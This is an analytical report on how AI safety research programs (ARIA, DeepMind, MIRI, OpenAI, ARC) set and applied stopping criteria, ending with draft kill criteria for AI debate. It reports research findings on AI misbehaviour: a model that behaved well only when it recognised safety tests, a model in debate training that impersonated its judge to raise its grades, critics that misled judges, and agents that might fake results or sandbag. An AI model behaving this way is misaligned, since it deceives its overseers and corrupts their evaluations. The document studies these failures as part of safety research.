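These results support Dalrymple's position on proof search and on checking software. They are less relevant to his other objectives, such as modeling an uncertain physical system or training a controller to run one. Funding a program for those objectives with a smaller award might have been a reasonable alternative to cancelling the whole area.

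### Redundant, or refuted?

The machine-learning area was supposed to challenge the claim that provably safe AI could not compete economically. ARIA cancelled it before anyone had trained the controllers that would have tested this, so the cancellation is not evidence for or against the claim. Dalrymple argued that ARIA no longer needed to pay a specialist team to develop the abilities, which could be true even if the approach works very well.

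The argument also covers only part of what the £18 million was for. ARIA had wanted a nonprofit with strong security and a board answerable to the public interest, because it thought the technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands. Progress at AI companies does not create such an institution. Under the 2024 plan, researchers would have kept most of their machine-learning methods secret. Dalrymple now hopes the companies will use ARIA's open-source tools to train their next models in formal reasoning. This makes sense if the companies will develop these abilities anyway, but it gives up the idea of keeping the abilities in a specially governed institution.

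Cancelling the award also left two practical gaps, because the new organization had been due to approve the requirements for the tools area's software in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis of May 2026, Ammann lists long-term maintenance of the tools as an open question.

A different part of the original plan does seem to have been wrong. ARIA says on its current program page, *Safeguarded AI*, that rapid progress ended up "falsifying the hypothesis" that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The applications area was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service, but that demonstration is less useful if anyone can get the riskier kind. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making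 society harder to attack.

Much of the technical agenda has therefore survived, but Dalrymple's main reason for it is now weaker. Cheaper launches weakened the case for DRACO in a similar way.

ARIA explained its decision publicly, which DARPA seldom does in its quantum program. Someone who wants to revive the machine-learning area in 2028 can look up why it ended and check whether general models acquired all four abilities.

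### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA then reviewed the applications area and dropped the planned second phase for physical systems such as energy networks and supply chains. It let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. One of the teams, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with industrial partners.

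In both areas ARIA stopped between phases, when it had planned the next awards but not made them. That is much cheaper and less disruptive than ending contracts halfway. It also means ARIA has not yet shown in this program that it would stop funding a team in the middle of its work.

Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. Ammann had helped run Safeguarded AI since before its launch and had taken part in the conversation that ended the machine-learning award, so the change brought more continuity than the fresh judgment DARPA expects of new managers.

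The new applications work builds on HACMS, whose verified software withstood attack on a real helicopter. Such software has been extremely expensive to produce. The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years to verify. ARIA wants to find out whether AI can now make verification practical for widely used software.

The need has also become more urgent. In its 2026 call, ARIA mentions an Anthropic model that found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Ammann argues that finding and fixing flaws one at a time helps attackers and defenders about equally, while a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. But ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from methods such as tricking employees, which proofs about software can't prevent.

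### Eight-week sprints and a central red team

The call offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which would build and verify software, and one red team to attack it. Each blue team would receive roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The work runs until November 2027 in cycles of eight weeks:

- For six weeks, a blue team builds a component and proves that it has certain security properties. The red team can watch.
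- For one week, the red team tries to break the component.
- In the last week, the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

One of ARIA's suggested targets is SSH, the software that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. A team could begin with the part that handles messages from people who have not yet logged in, where a single error might let an attacker take over the machine. It could then expand the work to a complete replacement for existing SSH servers.

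This is a much better test than the demonstrations that Martin Marietta rehearsed for its self-driving vehicle. No organization can be on both sides. The red team may attack the assumptions behind a proof as well as the code, which matters because a proof shows only that software meets its specification, and the specification may leave out something an attacker can use. Teams must also publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for gaps that the red team missed.

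ARIA has since chosen eight projects and given them £22 million, according to its program page. It had expected the red team to deal with three to five blue teams at once, so the red team may have less time for each system than planned. The current funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, invites further proposals for quarterly review and says that ARIA may make no awards in a given round.

The short cycles are a sensible response to what happened in 2025. The machine-learning award would have committed one organization to a two-year plan while AI was changing every few months. A blue team can now drop a target that has become too easy before spending long on it.

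The call is less clear about failure. ARIA will judge projects on nine factors, including the realism of the threats they consider and their performance against the red team, but it gives no pass mark for them. After a successful attack, a team reviews its methods and chooses another target. It could choose an easier one, much as ARPA-E's directors sometimes lowered a milestone after a team missed it. ARIA should at least be able to see this from the red team's reports.

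Changing targets also doesn't address the risk that the whole program is redundant. If general models can verify an SSH server unaided by mid-2027, the teams can always move on to a harder target. ARIA could learn more by giving each new target to an off-the-shelf model for a few days before a sprint begins. If the model regularly did as well as the teams, ARIA would have good reason to spend the rest of the money elsewhere.

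The program now depends more openly on outside AI than the original design did. Dalrymple planned to keep the most powerful system in a secure box and let out only solutions that had passed the checker. In Ammann's thesis, fleets of AI agents would do much of the work. She acknowledges that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and asks whether ARIA should assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". This time the assumption is written down as something to monitor, but no result is specified that would show it had failed.

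## Alignment agendas dropped or redirected by the people running them

ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award before the main work began, so nobody found out whether that work would have succeeded. Google DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have each dropped or cut back alignment research already under way. Different things went wrong in each case. At DeepMind, a much simpler method outperformed the one being studied. MIRI's leaders lost hope in a project they had kept mostly private. OpenAI broke up a team less than a year into a four-year plan. At ARC, an AI system disproved a conjecture that had taken up about a person-year of work. Anyone considering the same research can learn something different from the DeepMind, MIRI and ARC cases, but almost nothing from OpenAI's.

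### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns every word into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. They are hard to interpret because each number helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

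Here *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a pattern and each *f* is that pattern's strength. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so a few patterns have to account for each word. Researchers try to name each pattern by looking at the texts in which it is active. One pattern might respond to question marks and another to violence. The most ambitious hope was that the patterns would be the model's own concepts, which would let researchers read what the model was thinking, including any plan to deceive them.

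Because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the patterns, researchers judged autoencoders largely by how accurately they reproduced the activations with a given number of patterns. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later regretted relying on this measure. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, the team says it made "significant tactical errors". It had reduced the reconstruction error without knowing how small the error needed to be for the method to be useful.

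The team eventually tried a different kind of test, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, autoencoders should already do something useful that methods requiring fewer resources could not. They wanted a task that had objective answers, mattered to people outside the field and was likely to favor autoencoders. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by "jailbreaks", tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

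The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts. The hardest test used another 3,850 from different sources, including two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those that combined a quoted dangerous request with an instruction to repeat it in capital letters.

The competing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the prompt is probably harmful. The team expected a linear probe to pick up quirks of the training prompts. They thought a classifier limited to a few readable patterns would be more likely to learn the idea of harm itself, and so to recognize harm in a prompt that used a new jailbreak.

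Instead, the linear probe scored about 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar prompts, which means it almost always ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. A classifier using a single autoencoder pattern could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 patterns, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

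The team found a possible reason when it trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. The probe's score dropped by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder seems to have discarded information that mattered mostly in new situations, which a safety monitor has to handle.

The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because one had helped the team clean the data. While preparing the data, the team noticed the autoencoder's pattern for question marks, realized that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and removed this clue. Removing it presumably improved the performance of both the autoencoder and the linear probe that beat it.

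DeepMind gave basic research on autoencoders lower priority but did not abandon the method. Smith and colleagues write that their own result would not have been enough to change direction. They also relied on other negative findings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the apparent advantages of autoencoders with simpler methods. A companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline. Their project and DeepMind's are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

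Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind had tested the wrong claim. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task. It would win only if classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that might be false for reasons unrelated to autoencoders. He thought a fairer test would let people read the patterns an autoencoder finds and decide which ones a classifier may use. His own group had done this to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's occupations, without data labeled by gender. He conceded that simply deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well on the same task.

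This objection is serious because a test is unfair to a method if even a perfect version of the method would fail it. Smith and colleagues partly accept it, saying they are now much less sure that an ideal autoencoder should have won. In the discussion with Marks, DeepMind's side replied that the decision rested on several failed tasks, a growing list of technical defects and successes that mostly seemed contrived. Marks accepted much of this but thought some of the evidence counted against interpretability as a whole. If a plain classifier can do a job, researchers may not need to understand the model's concepts to do it.

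Later evidence has supported DeepMind on the narrower question of whether autoencoders find the right patterns. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features while accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A language model's activations may be organized differently, but the result shows that an autoencoder can do well on the old measure while missing most of what it is supposed to find.

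By the end of 2025 the team had also given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now ties its work to tasks that it can measure on current models and that bear on a specific safety goal.

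His main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to have stopped misbehaving in safety tests but had become better at recognizing them. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of bad behavior rose from zero to about 8 percent. Autoencoders did no better than this simple technique.

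DeepMind's researchers may still explore out of curiosity, but after two weeks they aim to stop and look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they move on. This comes close to a kill criterion and is much stricter than anything the team applied to autoencoders in 2024. It could wrongly end work on ideas that take longer to develop, though other groups can still pursue them. The team still uses autoencoders to search models for things nobody thought to ask about.

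### MIRI's private project

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was working on alignment long before the large AI companies were. In 2017 it moved much of its effort to new research directions, most of which it kept secret for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. It hoped to find a practical foundation for AI, other than gradient descent, that would make systems easier to align. Developers use gradient descent to produce modern AI systems through many small automatic adjustments, which leave nobody with a clear account of how the finished system works.

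In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was not sure whether the way MIRI had carried out the research was to blame. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* states more mildly that MIRI had made less concrete progress than expected and was looking for new approaches.

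Lack of money does not explain the decision. *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, a newsletter from the same period, describes MIRI's finances as good and says it would not hold a fundraiser that winter. MIRI did continue its older theoretical work on the mathematics of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

Soares and Yudkowsky deserve some credit for stopping the project after less than four years and saying so publicly. They had favored it from the start, and Staw's experiment suggests that such people tend to persist. But MIRI had published no test or deadline for the project, so outsiders knew only that its leaders had lost hope in it. Someone who wanted to try a similar approach today could not look up which idea had failed, or whether any had. Secrecy may have been justified while the work looked promising, but it made the failure much less useful to others.

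MIRI later changed its strategy more fundamentally. By 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. They were judging the whole field against the speed of AI progress, rather than reacting to the failure of one project. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

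In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, described a research push that had produced essentially nothing as "absolutely the right bet". The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so it may have been a later project than the one Soares described. The opinion is reasonable, since a good bet can lose, but nobody outside MIRI can assess it without knowing how the odds looked when MIRI made the bet and what would have counted as losing.

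### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a more public and more definite plan. A new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would have four years to try to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to judge a model's answers, and the company expected this to stop working once models could do things people could not evaluate.

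The team intended to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work. To make sure that this first system was itself trustworthy, the team would:

1. train it on tasks too hard for people to grade, with help from other AI systems
2. search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model
3. deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment

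The last step is a good exam because the team could fail it. OpenAI also said in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it had been solved, so the team could not declare success on its own. But in the announcement OpenAI gave no dates for intermediate results and did not say what it would do if those results were poor.

OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to this. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests for more computing power. They spoke anonymously and may have sympathized with the team, but they agreed about the shortfall, and OpenAI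 did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of them said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in every year, 5 percent in each of the four years, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the total in the last. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until July 2026 and still claimed to be keeping its promise.

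The team did not last that long. Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning. The team had relied on Sutskever's standing in the company when arguing for its share of computing power.

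Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by stressing rigorous testing and tight feedback loops. That preference is legitimate and similar to the one DeepMind's interpretability team later adopted. But DeepMind's team had results showing its old approach was doing badly, whereas OpenAI cited no such results when it broke up the Superalignment team, which had used ten of its 48 months. In December 2023 the Superalignment team had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. Kahn describes these experiments as successful, and one of his sources said a lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

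The dissolution is therefore evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it is little evidence about the research. The four-year deadline would not have been a fair test even if the team had survived. If the team had reached July 2027 without a solution, its members could truthfully have said that they never had the resources the plan assumed. ARPA's speech program also ran short of money, but its teams still took the final test. To make its deadline meaningful, OpenAI would have needed to state how much computing power the team would get each year and protect that amount from the executives allocating the rest.

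Others have continued parts of the plan. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) came out of a fellowship program run by Anthropic, the company Leike joined after leaving OpenAI. AI agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a model. They worked on ten known problems, such as deception and excessive flattery, and their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

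This is progress toward an automated alignment researcher, and it came before OpenAI's original deadline. But Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks so that they could use a score to tell whether a method worked. The Superalignment team was mainly worried about tasks where no such score exists and the human judge can be fooled. OpenAI has also kept working on alignment. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of measurement the company uses: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior.

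### ARC and the no-coincidence conjecture

ARC, a small nonprofit, does mostly mathematical research, so some of its beliefs can be mathematically disproved, unlike DeepMind's and MIRI's. It wants to estimate how often an AI model would fail catastrophically, even when failures are too rare to show up in testing. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure. ARC hopes to work out the failure rate from the model's internal structure, then train the model to reduce it.

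This can work only if a network's surprising behavior has an explanation that a computer can use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its belief that it does on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of pi were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this informal idea into a statement that someone could refute.

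The statement concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that the original can always be recovered from the output. A circuit that works on 3*n* bits has property *P* if none of the 2^(2*n*) inputs ending in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

A circuit that scrambled its bits at random would almost never have this property. Each of the inputs would have a 1 in 2^*n* chance of producing *n* zeros at the end, so the chance that none of them does is about

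(1 − 2^(−*n*))^(2^(2*n*)) ≈ *e*^(−2^*n*).

With *n* = 3 there are 64 such inputs, and the chance is about 1 in 5,000. With *n* = 10 it is less than 1 in 10^440. A circuit with the property almost certainly has some special structure. The simplest example flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones.

ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice about it, and has two features:

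- For every circuit with property *P*, some piece of advice makes the program accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

For the bit-flipping circuit, the advice could be that it flips every bit. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some explanation of this kind, and that random circuits almost never do. The explanation need not be a proof, and the program may accept some circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject all of those, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, a claim about the power of short proofs that most experts believe is false. ARC's claim is much weaker because the program has to reject only 99 percent of random circuits, but many theoretical computer scientists still expect the conjecture to be wrong.

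ARC had to revise the conjecture because an earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, had a loophole. A checking program could have passed without using any explanation, by trying a few random inputs and accepting if they all gave 1. Harpy had met its target by using a narrow grammar, but ARC found the equivalent loophole in its conjecture before publishing it.

The conjecture also comes with something close to a kill criterion. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, "we would like to know", and that it might then lose faith in its approach and choose another. A copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle* on the Alignment Forum adds that ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and that its belief in the overall agenda depends at least partly on the conjecture. DeepMind, MIRI and OpenAI made no comparable statement about what would change their minds.

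The criterion has some weaknesses. It has no deadline, and ARC was not working directly on the conjecture when it published it. ARC also thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, so the conjecture could fail this test but probably never pass it. A refutation might also depend on an accident of wording. Jacob Hilton of ARC has said that the group would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had the property, because the property would then be no coincidence. Such a result would show that ARC had chosen a bad example, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether neural networks have explanations.

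The conjecture still appears to be open as of early December 2026. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose testing the idea on random neural networks, which are closer than circuits to what ARC cares about. They prove that very wide networks give nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. A skeptic who accepts that assumption could therefore refute the original by refuting a stronger version.

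ARC has shifted its attention to a related but more concrete goal, which is to beat random testing at estimating a network's average output. Critics had doubted that a computer could ever find the explanations ARC wanted. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a defender replied that similar arguments would seem to show that ordinary training can't work either, though it does. Such a dispute is hard to settle by argument. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) reports that ARC made faster progress after adopting the new goal.

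ARC calls the belief behind this goal the matching sampling principle. The principle is that for any computation with random inputs, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as well as random sampling. A mechanistic method works from the structure of the computation and never assumes that unseen inputs behave like the ones already tested. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can strictly refute the principle.

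In 2026 ARC tried to get around this with a stronger conjecture. The squared error of random sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of samples. The sum of these errors over *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on grows without limit, though very slowly. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always does slightly better, by enough to keep the sum finite. If that were true, ARC could have asked AI systems to look for methods with a finite sum, which is a precise property, instead of mechanistic methods.

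On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this is not always possible. An unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample when ARC had worked on the subject for about six months and was about to publish. ARC checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The counterexample disproves a closely related version of the main conjecture, and Hilton and colleagues think the main conjecture is very likely false too. They are confident that the counterexample reveals a basic obstacle and does not depend on a loophole.

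ARC stopped prioritizing this line of research. It kept the methods it had found for particular problems, such as estimating what fraction of possible answers satisfy a random logical formula. Hilton and colleagues call the project a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the start, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARIA gave up its machine-learning award for much the same reason. ARC might have saved part of the person-year by asking the best available AI system to look for a counterexample at the start and about once a month afterward, though the model that succeeded may not have existed when the work began.

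The refutation was unambiguous, but ARC says it has only slightly changed its confidence in the wider agenda. That is logically sound, because the failed conjecture was that mechanistic methods can always beat sampling, and the agenda needs them only to match it. Even so, ARC is judging its own agenda, and the agenda could continue without this conjecture. It would be harder for ARC to stay confident if the no-coincidence conjecture were refuted, since ARC has already said how much the agenda depends on it.

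In June 2026, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted in a personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find a network's hidden structure and use it. This may be ARC's most important difficulty, and no single theorem will settle it. "Continued failure will be a huge red flag," the researcher wrote, without saying how long it would have to continue.

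## Writing kill criteria for an alignment agenda

Kill criteria are easier to write for debate than for ARC's agenda, because several groups have run quantitative tests of debate. It is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a judge who could not find the flaw in one system's answer alone will recognize it once the other, equally capable system points it out.

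In most current experiments, a weaker AI model replaces the human judge. Often one model, the proposer, gives an answer and another, the critic, looks for mistakes in it.

### Heilmeier's questions, put to debate

Nobody runs debate as a DARPA-style program, so the answers to the eight questions have to come from several groups' papers.

1. What are you trying to do? Train AI systems to answer honestly when people cannot check the answers. An outsider could recognize success, because the systems would be right more often and would fool their judges less often.

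2. How is it done today? Developers can use one AI model to grade another's answers during training, but the second model may learn to fool the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, watched this happen on math problems at Google DeepMind. The model began adding comments that impersonated the judge. About 90 percent of its answers did this by the time training was 30 percent complete. Its grades kept rising while its accuracy fell.

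3. What is new, and why should it work? Most earlier experiments used debate only to help a judge reach a verdict. DeepMind's team used it to train the model, which played both proposer and critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one. Training on the known correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of collapsing.

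4. Who cares? Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe one possible user, an AI company that gives research tasks to an AI agent in a sealed datacenter. The agent works for 12 hours, replacing a week or two of human labor, and sends back something like a research paper. The company needs to know that the agent is not faking results.

5. What are the risks? Human judgments have to be good enough to reward the truth. A dishonest debater must not be able to win with an "obfuscated argument", whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. The model also must not hold back in training by avoiding strategies that would win. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to guarantee this last condition, and they say that nobody can make a strong safety argument from debate with current techniques.

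6. How much will it cost? There are only partial answers. DeepMind's debate training took more steps than training without a critic, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitates training by generating many answers, critiques and rebuttals and selecting the winners. This takes about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. On the cost of the judge's time, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have an encouraging theorem. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and steps that are simple to check, which most research arguments don't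 have.

7. How long will it take? Buhl and colleagues list five areas that need more research but give no dates for any of them. Eight years have passed since the original proposal.

8. What are the exams? Arcadia Alignment comes closest to setting one. It calls good results in its simulation "necessary but not sufficient" for real training to work. On 28 problems in coding, formal proof and visual puzzles, adding a critic generally improved the proposer's accuracy, but optimizing the critic as well made no detectable difference.

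These answers cover current practice and risks well. DARPA's Tech Council would probably reject the ones on cost and time, and none of the eight describes a result that would persuade anyone to stop.

### Three draft criteria

The criteria in the table are illustrations that no group has adopted. One would end the use of a method in a particular setting, another would end a grant, and the third would end a funder's support for the whole agenda. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer. In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to defend.

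| | Method audit | Training test | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could stop | Using debate to grade one kind of task with one set of models | A grant to train models by debate | New funding for debate as a way for people to oversee AI |
| Measure | How well the critic and the judge, working separately, tell right answers from wrong ones; how often the judge checks the critic's claims | Share of the gap between ordinary AI grading and training on correct answers that debate closes; the judge's reliability | Accuracy of non-expert judges after a debate and after open consultancy |
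| Threshold to continue | Critic at least 3 points better; judge checks claims in at least 70% of verdicts | At least 25% of the gap at the end of training, with no clear fall in reliability | An advantage for debate that chance would rarely produce, with 400 people in each group |
| Date | Before each new use | 12 months after the grant begins | End of 2028, with at most two studies |
| Who decides | Staff who did not build the critic | An outside laboratory with unpublished questions | A panel whose members have no debate funding |
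| If it fails | Grade the task another way | No second-year money for this version of debate | No new debate grants; current ones run to their end |

The method audit comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which tested debate with five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. For three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy. In those pairs, the critic was much better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs. Their critics were at most 0.7 points better than their judges, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. One judge checked answers in 82 percent of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31 percent under debate.

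The audit therefore gives the right answer for all five pairs. This is limited support, because Elasky and colleagues worked out the condition from the same five pairs, and they call it a hypothesis. Every critic also came from the same family of models as its judge. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a commenter pointed out that such a critic might miss the same errors as the judge. A fair trial would use the audit to predict the results for new pairs, including some whose critic and judge come from different companies, before anyone ran the debates.

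The audit could also wrongly stop an agenda if a funder applied it to training. DeepMind's model started out slightly worse than its judge at solving the math problems, so it might have failed an audit on the first day, but it overtook the judge after a little training.

A full debate may be unnecessary even if it passes the audit. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique with no rebuttals worked as well as a full debate for grading. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers try to settle their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 points worse. A developer should include both alternatives in the audit to avoid finding out late that another method works better, as DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders.

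DeepMind's debate experiment would pass the training test, because it closed 45 percent of the gap at its peak and the judge stayed reliable. But the team's early runs would have failed, because critiques had no length limit and the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. The team fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer, so a deadline set too early would have stopped work that was about to succeed. Kenton and colleagues still expect a model to learn to fool its judge unless developers restrict the players, and they worry that short critiques leave no room to explain subtle errors.

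They also describe a concurrent experiment at another group in which the proposer became more accurate even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. That result would pass on accuracy but fail on reliability. Whether it ought to fail depends on what the developer needs. A company that will use only the proposer's answers could tolerate a dishonest critic for a while, but one that wants to rely on the judge's verdicts could not.

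Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) is a harder case. They trained models on a version of debate designed to defeat obfuscated arguments, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. The models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimates or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that the training method is at fault, not just the size of the models. But they used a model with only one billion parameters, which sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The training test would have ended their grant, and the funder would have learned little about larger models. The criterion needs an entry condition, for example that the untrained model follows the rules of the debate at least 99 percent of the time.

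The best evidence for the human test comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it at about 50 percent.

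This is encouraging, but it would not satisfy the human test. The consultant had to defend the false statement half the time, and an open consultant would probably have defended the true one more often. The groups were also small, with only about 90 and 80 people, judging by the reported percentages. The 9-point difference in their final scores could easily be due to chance, although the debate group had started 10 points lower. People who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

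With 400 people in each group, a study would miss a true advantage of 10 points about 20 percent of the time, leading to a false stop. If the funder allows a second study, the chance that both miss the advantage falls to about 4 percent, but a useless method also gets a second chance to pass by luck.

A pass would not justify using debate with AI judges, and developers would need AI judges for most training because people are too slow. In the same research, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which may have been due to chance.

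The three levels need different standards because the consequences of a mistake differ. A developer who wrongly rejects debate for one task can try it again next month, whereas a funder who wrongly ends the agenda may lose the people who know how to do it. But an agenda can continue indefinitely if its supporters answer every failure with a new version of the method, so before the human test, debate researchers should have to name the version they consider best and accept the result for that version. The theorists' recursive debates and Elasky and colleagues' single critique are different enough that a result for one could have almost no bearing on the other.

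### Hallmarks for work with no correct answer

The method audit and the training test both need an answer key. But the tasks people most want debate for, such as judging a research plan, don't have one. DARPA faced a similar difficulty in its Communicating with Computers program, whose systems wrote stories and music with people and helped them explore cancer biology.

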